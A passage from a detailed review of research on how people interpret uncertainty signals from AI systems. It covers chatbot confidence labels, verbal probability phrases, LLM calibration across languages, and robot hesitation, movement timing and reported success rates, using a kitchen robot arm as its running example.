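- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons plus a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful

Participants studied the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. They also rated their trust in the chatbot, then rated it again after learning whether the answer was correct.

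People who saw a confidence indicator gave answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. A rating of 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 meant "mostly accurate", so even low-confidence answers scored closer to mostly accurate. The gap of 0.15 was about as large as the gap in ratings between answers that were actually right and those that were wrong. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the effect of high versus low confidence depended on the form of the indicator, although the percentages shown for the two levels were 55 points apart.

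The result doesn't show that people ignored the signs. Participants rated how accurate the answer was, a wording that itself encourages them to judge what share of the answer is correct, and their ratings can't show what probability of being correct they had in mind. They also had no decision to make and nothing at stake. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a confidence sign will strongly change what people believe the first time they see it. The format also mattered little. Initial trust was highest with plain labels and lowest with percentages, but the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations.

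Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when people learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points if the sign had shown high confidence and by 0.41 if it had shown low confidence. The effect of the sign also depended on whether the answer was right, and Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are particularly damaging to trust. One interviewee had predicted that a confident wrong answer would make them "very mad" and would probably put them off AI.

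This dependence was statistically detectable but explained only about 0.1% of the remaining variation in how trust changed. Trust can also fall further because it started higher. If one person's trust drops from 4 to 2 after a wrong answer and another's drops from 3.5 to 2, the first has fallen further, but both now trust the chatbot equally. The experiment is good evidence that confidence raises expectations, which an error then disappoints. It is less clear whether a confident error leaves people with less trust than a hesitant one.

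The researchers suggest that conservative indicators may be preferable, because people mind following bad advice more than missing good advice. But a robot arm that succeeds 80% of the time and shows 60% would keep its owner in the kitchen to watch attempts that don't need supervision.

### Decimals and traffic lights

With colours, people don't have to interpret a number, but the designer has to choose where one colour ends and the next begins. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) compared numbers with colours in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, a study of 104 people who played customer-service staff. For each customer email, a simulated AI ranked eight ready-made replies. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light.

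The researchers told participants that the top-ranked reply was correct 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the top-ranked reply was wrong and the correct one was ranked second.

| | Top reply (wrong) | Second reply (correct) | Correct choices with decimals | Correct choices with colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email VI | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Email IX | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

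The group shown colours did worse on email VI and better on email IX. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light steered people away from the correct reply to email VI, while the two yellow lights on email IX made the replies look equally good, so people had to compare them for themselves. For people who saw decimals instead, the reply marked 0.57 still looked best.

Each pattern comes from a single email, and everyone saw the emails in the same order, so the difficulty of those emails may explain part of the result. The group with decimals also did better on one email where the AI was right, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Self-rated workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

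A correct choice on these two emails doesn't prove understanding either. If the scores were calibrated, a reply scored 0.57 would be right more often than one scored 0.43, and a person with no other information should choose the higher-scored reply. Some of the people who got email IX wrong may have read the decimals correctly.

The kitchen arm would have the same boundary problem. If its light turned from yellow to green at 80%, the owner would see different colours for a 79% and an 81% chance of success, but the same colour for 81% and 99%. The boundary would suit an owner only if it matched the chance of success at which their decision changes. In the earlier example, the owner should watch whenever success is less than 90% likely, so if the light turned green at 80%, they would stop watching too soon.

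### Phrases such as "very good chance"

A robot that speaks can express uncertainty with a phrase instead of a number or colour. Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, tested 16 such phrases online with 297 native English speakers. They mainly wanted to help robotics researchers explain risks to study participants, journalists and politicians, but a robot could use the same phrases.

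The researchers put the phrases into sentences about driving, such as "It is almost certain that you avoid the collision with another car." The driver was either "you" or "your autonomous vehicle", and the outcomes ranged from avoiding harm to causing it. Participants turned phrases into percentages and percentages into phrases. They also interpreted the phrases without driving context and sorted them from most to least probable. Some answered questions about "likelihood" and others about "certainty".

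For likelihood, the researchers' model predicted these choices:

| Percentage shown | Predicted phrase |
|---|---|
| 0% or 10% | almost no chance |
| 20% | little chance |
| 30% or 40% | probably not |
| 50% or 60% | better than even |
| 70% or 80% | very good chance |
| 90% or 100% | almost certain |

The answers varied more than the table suggests. When given a percentage, the models predicted the exact phrase only about a quarter of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. They were better at predicting the percentage from a phrase, getting it exactly right about half of the time and within 10 points about 80% of the time.

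The root-mean-square error was nevertheless about 22 percentage points. For both figures to hold, the remaining fifth of the answers must have been off by roughly 45 points. Most listeners would therefore understand a robot's phrase about as intended, but a minority would get it badly wrong. Bartneck and Moltchanova conclude that phrases reliably convey only whether the odds are above or below even. A robot could use "very good chance" to indicate that it will probably succeed, but not to distinguish 80% from 70%.

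Some of the large errors may have come from the word "certainty". A speaker who thinks a crash is very unlikely gives it a low probability but is very certain that it won't happen. When the question asked about certainty, some participants gave high percentages to phrases that describe unlikely events. The model's prediction for "probably not" was 30% inside a driving sentence and 70% on its own. The researchers suspect that the negative wording caused confusion, and they advise against it. The 70% also fits the other meaning of certainty, since someone who thinks an event is 30% likely is 70% sure that it won't happen. A robot's report of "low confidence" could be confusing in the same way, because people could think the robot expects to fail or that it doesn't know whether it will succeed.

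People interpreted the phrases in much the same way whether or not the outcome was desirable. It also made little difference whether the driver was a person or a car, which suggests that people don't need separate definitions for machines. But the participants were filling in an online questionnaire, and Bartneck and Moltchanova acknowledge that people sitting in a Tesla on autopilot might give more weight to the consequences. They recommend using a phrase together with a number.

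### Ranges and languages

Even a single reader may take a phrase to mean a range of values. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini to write answers in seven languages with varying degrees of confidence. They asked native speakers how likely the model seemed to think its answer was, and let them give a lower and an upper bound. Between seven and ten people judged each of the 560 expressions.

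The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English, 22 in Italian and 29 in Hindi. The true spread is probably wider. To filter out careless workers, the researchers excluded anyone who put the lower bound of a high-certainty expression below 40% or the upper bound of a low-certainty one above 60%. This rule would also exclude a careful reader who understood an expression the opposite way, as some of Bartneck and Moltchanova's participants may have done.

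Readers of Italian and Hindi gave higher values to the least certain phrases than readers of the other five languages did. Japanese readers gave lower values to the most certain phrases than all other readers did. These differences may come from the readers, but the phrases also varied between languages, so GPT-5 mini may have written weaker ones in Japanese. Either way, a company that translates a robot's phrases can't assume that the translations will convey the same degree of certainty.

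Terranova and colleagues also compared ways of obtaining confidence from language models on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by how often a model gave the same answer when asked several times. Phrases expressing confidence, which the researchers converted to probabilities using readers' judgements, came third. Numbers stated by the models came last.

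A designer who lets a language model speak for a robot therefore faces a trade-off. People agree more closely on what "80%" means than on what "probably" means, but the model may have less basis for the number. Switching from a number to a phrase could reduce the estimation error in the earlier equation but increase the reading error. Displaying a number computed from internal probabilities would avoid this trade-off, though that number still wouldn't be the arm's chance of shelving the cup.

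Terranova and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions consistently improved the calibration of the confidence they expressed, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on other tasks.

### Explanations that sound convincing

Chatbots often give no explicit sign of confidence, so people have to infer it from the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. For each of 40 questions, the 301 participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers had also recorded the model's internal probability, which participants never saw.

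When readers relied on the models' ordinary explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities were a much better guide. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model and question type | Model's internal probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
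| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers also tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. For GPT-3.5, readers' expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.29. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made them harder than a typical sample. A reader used to a chatbot that is usually right would have been too optimistic for that reason alone.

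In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose and fell with the phrase, so they understood it. They were also more confident the longer the explanation was. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and the briefest version gave only the answer and the phrase, in about 9 words. The extra length didn't help people spot errors. Their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

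Each question appeared with every phrase, whatever the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase matched that confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations.

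This result is simulated, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the phrases more. Still, it shows that much of the gap arose because the ordinary explanations left out information, not because people couldn't understand uncertainty.

Better estimates didn't lead to better answers, however. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't improve their choices. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

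### From text answers to a robot arm

None of these experiments showed participants a working robot. Percentages are probably ambiguous when robots display them too, and may be more so. Shelving a cup has stages, takes time and can go partly wrong, so "80%" could refer to more things than it could for a quiz answer. An owner watching the cup move towards the shelf may naturally interpret it as "80% of the way".

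The weather study gives reason to doubt that owners will correct their misunderstandings through experience, even though they can see a robot's failures. Dutch forecasters had been giving chances of rain since 1975, and by 2002 people in Amsterdam had seen what followed thousands of forecasts, yet most still chose the wrong interpretation. Across the five cities, people who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right one (a correlation of 0.2). Seeing whether it rained isn't enough to learn what the percentage means, because a single dry or wet day fits every interpretation that allows for it. Similarly, an owner who sees an intact cup can't tell from it whether 80% referred to the grasp or the whole job.

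Visible outcomes may instead outweigh the display. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, after people learned whether the chatbots' answers were correct, trust in the chatbots that had answered correctly and incorrectly differed by nearly two standard deviations, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. A robot's owner sees the outcome of every attempt. If owners react as strongly, the display will matter most before they have seen the arm succeed or fail, and they will then be giving one outcome too much weight. The comparison isn't exact, because the chatbot users had learned the truth about the answer they had rated, while the owner has to judge how the arm will handle the next cup. A later section covers how people use a robot's past success rate to make that judgement.

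The cost of failure may affect an owner's behaviour more than their understanding. People trusted the medical answers less than the others and rated them as less accurate. In Warren and colleagues' tests, the effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy and trust didn't depend reliably on the topic, although they suggest that confidence signs had weaker effects on medical questions. Higher stakes seem to have made people generally warier without clearly changing how they read the sign. Similarly, an owner might understand 80% the same way for a plastic cup and a crystal glass, but stay to watch only the glass.

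A confidence display could in one respect be more useful on a robot than in a chat. When the quiz participants had doubts, they lacked the knowledge to give a better answer, but an owner who doubts the arm can stand nearby and catch the cup without knowing why the attempt might fail.

The effect of long explanations could be harmful if it carries over to robots. A robot that plans with a language model can describe fluently and in detail how it will lift a cup, and the description may make its owner more confident even if it contains no information about the grip. No study described here tested this.

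A physical robot also moves while its screen shows a number, and people may judge its confidence by how slow or hesitant the movement is as well as by the number. The next section compares movement with screens and includes a pill-packing experiment that used icon arrays, which are grids of symbols that show a probability as a proportion.

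## How people read hesitation and speed compared with a screen

Many robot arms have no screen, and an owner washing up at the sink may not look at one anyway. The kitchen arm could instead show uncertainty through movement, by pausing above the guest's cup before closing its gripper or by carrying the cup more slowly. The owner would then have to recognise the delay as a signal and judge how uncertain the arm is.

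### Turning confidence into waiting time

Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It’s Not What You Do, It’s How You Do It*, built a robot that picked up puzzle pieces with a magnet and placed them in numbered boxes, following spoken instructions. Before it grabbed or dropped a piece, it hovered for a time set by this rule:

waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − confidence)

At 80% confidence the robot waited 0.6 seconds, and at 20% it waited 2.4 seconds. It also moved faster when it was more confident.

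When the robot chose a piece, "confidence" meant the difference in probability between its two best guesses about which piece the speaker wanted. If it gave a green T-shape a probability of 0.5 and a red one 0.3, its confidence was 0.2. When it chose a box, confidence depended only on time. It stayed at 1 for four seconds after the robot's last action, then dropped to 0.05 by the tenth second. As with the coffee-carrying arm described earlier, this confidence was about what the person wanted, not whether the robot would succeed.

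Hough and Schlangen compared this robot with a version that always waited 1.5 seconds and moved at the same top speed. Both versions changed course when the speaker corrected them. Twelve students watched videos of the two versions and, after each piece, rated how confident the robot seemed in its decisions. The researchers discarded one student's answers, leaving 11 people's ratings of eight clips for each version.

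The ratings correlated with the robot's internal confidence at 0.73 when its movement expressed that confidence, and at 0.40 when its timing was fixed. People could still learn something from the fixed timing version, probably because a robot that goes for the wrong piece and has to change course looks unsure at any speed.

The difference between the versions was statistically significant, but the test treated all 88 ratings of each version as independent, even though they came from 11 people watching the same eight clips. The two versions also appeared in separate recordings, so the robot's confidence may have varied more in one set, which would raise that version's correlation.

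A high correlation shows that people ranked the clips in roughly the right order, not that they read the level correctly. Suppose a robot's confidence in three clips is 20%, 50% and 80%, and an observer takes it to be 60%, 75% and 90%. The correlation is 1, yet the observer thinks the robot is probably right in the first clip, when it is probably wrong. The analysis could not have detected this error, because it measured each rating against the same person's average.

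### Icon arrays and slow movements

*Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), compared movement with a screen. The researchers first asked 60 people online to watch short videos of a robot arm packing boxes of pills and to classify its confidence. They tested six designs, so about ten people judged each one.

Three of the designs appeared on a phone attached to the arm. The most successful was an icon array of 100 small pill boxes, with the number of bright ones showing the robot's confidence. It had no digits. In the other three designs, the arm varied how long it waited above a box, how long it took to carry the box to the package, or both. Its timings fit these formulas:

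waiting time = 6 seconds × (1 − confidence)

travel time = 5 seconds + 5 seconds × (1 − confidence)

At 20% confidence, the arm waited 4.8 seconds and travelled for 9 seconds, a total of 13.8 seconds. The total was about 5.6 seconds at 95% confidence and 5 seconds at 100%.

Viewers classified the icon array correctly 79% of the time. The combination of waiting and travel time scored 67%, the best of the movement designs, while guessing among three levels would score about 33%. Averaging the results within each level shows where the two designs differed:

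| Confidence shown | Correct with icon array | Correct with waiting and travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Low (16–23%) | 83% | 97% |
| High (91–98%) | 77% | 53% |
| 100% | 77% | 50% |

Movement showed low confidence better than the screen did, but viewers could hardly distinguish high confidence from 100%. The overall score was 67%, which is what someone would get by always recognising low confidence and guessing between the other two levels. The timings explain this, because the movement took 14 seconds at low confidence, 5.6 at high confidence and 5 at 100%, and viewers can't tell the last two apart without timing them.

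Screens can have the same problem near the top of the scale. Only two in ten viewers correctly classified a bar graph showing 98%, and three in ten correctly classified a gauge showing 98%, presumably because both looked full. These proportions are rough because only about ten viewers saw each design.

### Packing pills beside the robot

Schömbs and colleagues then had 36 people work with the real arm in a laboratory. They told participants that a mishap at a factory might have made some pills defective. The robot assessed a box of pills, showed its confidence and put the box in a package. The participant added a box of safe pills, closed the package and decided whether it was ready to ship or needed more testing.

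Half of the participants saw the icon array and half saw the arm vary its waiting and travel time. Everyone first watched a video of the robot at 100% confidence, so the movement group knew how the arm moved at full confidence. A new owner would not have this baseline.

Each participant packed three batches of ten packages, in varying order. The robot showed low confidence (15–25%) in one batch, high confidence (above 90%) in another and 100% in the third. In the low and high batches, the researchers deliberately added noise by showing the opposite level for the fourth and seventh boxes. This changes the correct answer to one of their questions.

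After each batch, participants estimated the robot's average. If low boxes averaged 20% and high boxes 95%, the true average of the low batch was

(8 × 20 + 2 × 95) / 10 = 35%

and that of the high batch was 80%. The exact values varied within each range, but could not have moved either average by more than about five points.

| Batch | Average shown | Mean estimate, screen | Mean estimate, movement |
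|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | about 35% | 48% | 54% |
| High confidence | about 80% | 73% | 80% |
| 100% confidence | 100% | 76% | 88% |

Both groups put the three batches in the right order on average. The movement group's mean was almost exactly right for the high batch and closer than the screen group's for the 100% batch, but the screen group's mean was closer for the low batch. The screen group's means for the high and 100% batches differed by only three points, and individual answers varied so widely (standard deviations of 27 and 35 points) that this gap is not evidence that people saw a difference.

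Part of the error may come from the wording of the question, which asked for the robot's average "uncertainty" although both displays showed confidence. A participant who took the word literally would have answered 0% for the robot that was always certain. If four of the 18 people in the screen group did this and the rest answered 100%, the mean would have been 78%, close to the actual 76%.

The spread of the answers supports this explanation only for the screen group. That group's mean was 76% with a standard deviation of 35 points, so at least one person must have answered below 30%. The movement group's standard deviation was only 14 points, so nobody in it can have answered that low. But it would be odd for the same question to mislead only one group. Some people who saw the screen may instead have distrusted the robot's claim to be certain and given their own estimate.

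The scale also stopped at 100%, so every mistake in that batch lowered the mean. The movement group had another reason to answer below 100%, because they couldn't tell from a five-second journey whether the arm could go faster.

### Which packages people shipped

Participants' decisions followed the robot's signals more closely than their estimates did. On average they shipped 1.9 of the ten packages in the low batch, 7.2 in the high batch and 8.4 in the 100% batch. Someone who shipped all the boxes for which the robot showed high confidence, and no others, would have shipped two in the low batch and eight in the high batch, because two boxes in each of those batches showed the opposite level. People seem to have judged each box as it arrived, even if they later misjudged the average.

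The type of display affected how cautious participants were. Across the three batches, the movement group shipped an average of 7.0 packages out of ten and the screen group 4.7. In the 100% batch, 12 of the 18 people in the movement group shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of 18 in the screen group. That last comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time with groups of this size.

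Schömbs and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the participant shipped a package shown at 100% or sent any other package for testing. Movement led people to ship more packages, which was correct in the 100% batch but wrong in the other two. The movement group therefore did better in the 100% batch, but the screen group came closer overall to the correct average of 3.3 packages shipped per batch (ten in the 100% batch and none in the others).

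Comments from the two groups suggest a reason. Many people who saw the screen set a threshold, often 90% or 95%, and compared the percentage for each box with it. One person began accepting boxes at about 90% after seeing some at 20%. People who watched the arm described it as either confident or not confident, and none mentioned a threshold. This matches the online test, in which people could tell little more from the movement than whether the robot was seriously uncertain.

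This is a problem if the kitchen arm's owner needs to tell an 80% chance of success from a 95% chance, as in the earlier example, where watching was worthwhile whenever success was less than 90% likely. By the pill-packing formulas, an attempt would take 7.2 seconds at 80% and about 5.6 seconds at 95%. An owner who noticed the difference might still call both attempts "confident" and leave the room.

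People in the pill study had little reason to weigh risks this carefully, because sending a package for testing had no downside for them and the possible harm was deliberately severe. When a robot is shelving plastic cups, a mistake would do less harm, and the person deciding whether to watch has more to gain from walking away.

### A robot that is always certain

Several people who saw the screen became suspicious when the robot showed 100% for every box. One thought it "seemed too confident", and another suspected that a fault had made it overconfident. Six of the 18 changed their minds about at least one package in this batch, while nobody in the movement group did. A few people in the movement group were also suspicious, including one who thought the lack of hesitation meant the robot wasn't working properly.

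They had some reason to be suspicious, because a broken sensor could give a reading that never changes. But a perfect robot would also show 100% ten times if every box in the batch was sound.

Participants never learned whether any box was defective, so they couldn't tell these cases apart. For the same reason, the study can't show whether distrusting the robot was a mistake. The decisions labelled "correct" in the analysis are correct only if the robot's confidence was justified, which the experiment didn't establish. Average ratings of trust in the robot were fairly high and didn't differ significantly between displays or confidence levels.

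Schömbs and colleagues suggest that a robot that is repeatedly 100% certain should express this through ordinary movement rather than on a screen. That would avoid the suspicion, but it would also hide a useful warning if the robot were overconfident. When a robot misses its grasp but stays confident, as described earlier, an owner who sees "100%" above the empty gripper can tell that the number is wrong. An arm moving smoothly towards the shelf gives the owner less reason to look.

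The robot put every box in the package, even when its confidence was low. One participant had assumed that a completely unconfident robot wouldn't do this. If people generally expect a robot to stop when its confidence is very low, they may judge its confidence more by the fact that it continues than by the wait beforehand.

The study is also somewhat unclear about what the robot was confident of. The paper describes this confidence at one point as confidence that a box was defective and elsewhere as confidence that it was not. Participants' decisions show that they generally took high confidence to mean the pills were safe, but a hesitation has no label to show what the robot is unsure about. An arm that pauses over a cup may be unsure which cup the owner wants, how to hold it or whether it will break.

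### Doubt, a heavy cup or a fault

People draw conclusions from a robot's timing even when it isn't meant as a signal. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, showed people a robot arm carrying a cup along the same path at different speeds, with and without a pause. They first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words. Some called it "careful" or "deliberate", which suggests a capable robot taking its time, while others called it "hesitant" or "indecisive", which suggests one that doesn't know what to do.

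In a second experiment, 40 people rated four versions of the movement. A pause made the robot seem less confident, but also less competent, less natural and more negative in disposition. Slow movement lowered perceived confidence less and had no significant effect on perceived competence, but it made people think the cup was heavier.

If a designer slows the kitchen arm to express doubt, the owner may therefore think the cup is full. A pause signals doubt more strongly, but the owner may conclude that the arm is generally bad at its job, when it is only unsure about this cup. That would be the opposite of the specific trust that Lee and See recommend.

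Pauses also have a social meaning. When two people reach for the same object, one may pause to let the other go first, and researchers have reproduced this hesitation in robot arms. If the owner's hand is near the cup when the arm stops, they could reasonably take the pause as an offer to go first.

In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) write that a pause or slow approach may look like caution or uncertainty in one setting and like malfunction, inefficiency or obstruction in another. They asked dancers to guide a robot arm towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy, and published 66 of the resulting movements. The start and target were always the same, so the recordings differ only in how the arm moved between them. The dataset has no ratings from observers, so it shows how trained performers express three levels of hesitancy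 but not whether other people can tell them apart.

### Which movements look hesitant

More recent work breaks hesitation into parts. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, separate the gripper's velocity into movement along the line to the target and movement across it. The first part is

ρ = v · ĝ

where v is the velocity and ĝ is a direction of length 1 pointing at the target. When ρ is positive, the gripper is approaching, and when it is negative, the gripper is retreating. If ρ is zero, the gripper is either pausing or circling the target at a constant distance, which they call probing. They treat advance and retreat as signs of how committed the robot is, and sideways movement as a sign that it is gathering information.

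They combined these parts into four animations of an arm approaching an object. The confident arm paused once and never retreated. The curious arm looked at the object from different angles as it approached. The hesitant arm accelerated gently, paused five times and backed away three times, by 5 cm each time. The fearful arm jerked back once and shivered.

Fifty-five people watched the four animations side by side and chose a description for each:

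| Intended state | Chose the intended state | Most common mistake the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 47 of 55 (85%) | none reported |
| Curious | 29 of 55 (53%) | hesitant (13) |
| Hesitant | 34 of 55 (62%) | fearful (14) |
| Fearful | 38 of 55 (69%) | none reported |

Participants chose from the four intended states, "none" and "other", so anyone who had identified the confident, curious and fearful arms could have labelled the hesitant one by elimination. Before they saw these options, participants described each animation in their own words, and the most common word for the hesitant arm was "confused". An owner might give a hesitant arm more time but step in to help a confused one.

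Bector and colleagues also changed one feature at a time and asked which of two animations expressed the intended state more strongly. More retreats made the arm look more hesitant to 54 people and less hesitant to one. When the pause length changed, 36 people chose the longer pause and 5 the shorter. For the curious arm, people split 24 to 22 on pause length. Of the 20 changes tested, 13 produced a significant preference.

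These results suggest that the length of a single pause conveys little without the movements around it. The confident arm and the hesitant arm both paused for 1.67 seconds at a time, but the hesitant arm did so repeatedly, backed away between pauses and accelerated more gently. The same pause would mean 44% confidence under Hough and Schlangen's rule and 72% under the pill-packing rule, so someone who had learned to read one of these robots would misread the others.

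Backing away looks like the better signal of doubt, since a cup's weight would not explain why an arm retreats from it. But it may not show how likely the robot is to fail. The researchers set the features of each animation by hand, not from an estimate of uncertainty. They asked people what state the robot was in, not whether it would succeed or what it would do next. Participants also watched rendered videos, and a real arm that lurches back from a glass beside its owner's hand might alarm the owner.

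### Signals that people have to learn

A designer can also choose a gesture with no obvious meaning and let people learn what it predicts. Van den Brule and colleagues studied warning gestures that people had to learn to connect with the robot's poor performance. Bector and colleagues report that when such signals came before poor performance, they improved the interaction and gave people more appropriate expectations of the robot.

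A learned gesture can make people less likely to mistake a robot's uncertainty for a heavy cup or social hesitation, because they learn what the gesture means from what happens afterwards. But they need to see enough failures to learn this. Suppose the kitchen arm succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and makes a warning gesture before 15 of its 20 failures and 10 of its successes. In the first ten attempts, the owner would see only two or three gestures on average, with one or two before a failure, which is too few to tell whether the gesture is a useful warning or a quirk of the motor.

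The owner might never get a fair sample of what happens after the gesture. If they steady the cup when they see it, the cup survives and the gesture looks like a false alarm. Explaining the gesture would be quicker than letting people learn from experience, as the preview video was in the pill study, but they still would not know how often the robot fails after making it.

A pause is a less reliable sign of doubt when the robot also stops for other reasons. If the arm pauses from doubt in 20 of 100 attempts and pauses just as long in another 20 while its camera refocuses, only half of its pauses signal doubt. The owner may eventually stop noticing any of them. To prevent this, a designer would have to make accidental pauses rare or make the intended ones look different, for example by having the arm pull back.

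### An uncertain robot on the street

In laboratory studies, people know that the robot's behaviour means something because a researcher has asked them to judge it. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without that prompt. They drove a delivery robot around a university campus in Sydney by remote control and stopped it in front of a puddle full of leaves, as if it were unsure whether it could continue.

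When the robot stopped, a pair of binocular-like lenses flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a screen with the puddle highlighted, a description of the problem and a request for help. Most passers-by ignored the robot, so the researchers added a flag that waved and pointed, and later a two-note beep.

People helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people walked past. The number of helpers was low mainly because most people didn't notice the robot, not because they misread its signal.

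Interviews with 21 people who noticed the robot but walked on show more about how they read it. Nine didn't realise that it needed help. Two people took the waving flag as a greeting, and three thought the beep was meant to get attention, for example to warn people not to bump into the robot. Another nine understood that it was in difficulty but left it alone, often because it was someone else's property or because they felt unqualified to help. The remaining three were in a hurry. Some passers-by looked around for the person in charge, and one said they thought the robot was being tested.

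The robot's signals were therefore ambiguous even after it had stopped completely, the most extreme form of hesitation. The flag worked better with a beep than alone, and no one took the flag as a request for help until the researchers added the beep. In 27 of the 29 cases where people helped, they had looked through the lenses and read what the robot was unsure about. In the other two, they worked out the problem from the scene and cleared the path.

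A kitchen robot could pause or retreat to catch the attention of an owner who isn't looking at the screen, then display a short message explaining why, such as "I'm not sure I can grip this cup." The phrases and percentages covered earlier are also ambiguous, but they can at least specify which event the robot is uncertain about. None of the studies described here measured whether combining movement and text helps people predict success better than either signal alone.

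Seeing the robot's uncertainty did not generally reduce trust among the people who stopped. Ten said they trusted it more, six said it made little difference and only one trusted it less. These people had chosen to engage with a robot that delivered nothing to them, so they lost nothing when it failed. An owner who has to rescue the same arm every evening may react less favourably.

Some of this trust came from a belief about how the robot worked. Five people thought it was looking for information as part of its training, and one expected that once it had an answer, it could probably solve the same problem by itself next time. In fact, two researchers controlled the robot, and it resumed moving because one of them drove it forward. An owner who helps a hesitating robot arm with an unfamiliar cup may likewise expect it to manage the next one alone, whether or not its policy has changed.

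## Predicting what a learned policy will do from its reported success

An owner who reads "80%" correctly knows how often the arm fails, but not how. The rate also comes from particular tasks in particular places, so the owner has to judge whether it holds for other tasks or places.

Sheidlower and colleagues studied how members of the public use such rates. They took 16 household tasks from published evaluations of three robot models, along with the recorded success rates and videos of the robots at work. Seven of the tasks had a success rate of exactly 80%, including these four:

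| Task (80% success) | How the robot failed | Task judged most similar | Success rate on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a soup can to the refrigerator | Grasped the can, then stopped | Move a tea bottle to the refrigerator | 20% |
| Close the oven door | Missed the handle and left the door open | Push down the toaster lever | 20% |
| Lift the lid off a pan | Dropped the lid back onto the pan | Remove a battery from the sink | 70% |
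| Move a pot from the stove to the sink | Pushed the pot towards the edge of the stove | Move a banana from the stove to the sink | 80% |

An owner could reasonably leave the robot alone with a pot of soup, because its known failure is not getting a can into the refrigerator, but the pot might still end up on the floor.

Each 80% in the table comes from only five attempts. For four successes in five, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the long-run success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Each description of a failure is based on a single failed attempt.

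### What people did with real success rates

Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or who repeatedly failed a check that they had read the display. The remaining 101 considered all 16 tasks. For each one, they saw a picture of the robot before it started and some combination of four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimated success rate on the requested task
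- the robot's estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its recorded success rate on a similar task
- a description of how it had failed at that similar task

Each person saw all 16 possible combinations of the four, from none to all, once. They rated statements such as "I trust the robot to do the task on its own" on a five-point scale and then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers drew the outcome at random according to the task's real success rate, so about 80% of viewers saw the robot put the soup away.

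The researchers took the real success rates and failures and presented them to participants as the robot's own estimates. Participants therefore had a number that matched the odds for the video they were about to see, which a current robot could not provide.

Higher success rates made people more confident that the robot would succeed and more comfortable with it doing the task in their home. The success rate explained 26% of the variation in comfort, while the number of kinds of information shown explained about 1%. Neither kind of failure description increased comfort.

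All four kinds of information made people feel better able to judge the robot, but only the estimated success rate measurably improved their predictions, to 61.9% correct. Staff on the rehabilitation ward described earlier similarly became more confident in their answers without being right more often.

When people strongly agreed that the robot would succeed, the displayed estimate of success averaged only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues see this as possible miscalibration, since about one in four such attempts would fail. However, "strongly agree" does not correspond to a specific probability, and the tasks left little room for a higher average, because only one of the 16 had a success rate above 80%.

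### Comparing the predictions with simple rules

The 61.9% is hard to interpret without knowing what accuracy was possible. The paper's list of success rates implies that predicting success every time, whatever the display showed, would have been right 65.9% of the time on average.

A better rule is to predict success when the task's success rate is above one half and failure when it is below. For a task with success rate p, this rule is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Its expected accuracy over the 16 tasks is

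(1/16) × Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) = 75.9%

Nobody who knows only the success rates can expect to beat this figure.

| Way of predicting | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Success if the task's own rate is above one half | 75.9% |
| Success every time | 65.9% |
| Participants who saw the robot's estimate | 61.9% |
| Success if the similar task's rate is above one half | 49.1% |

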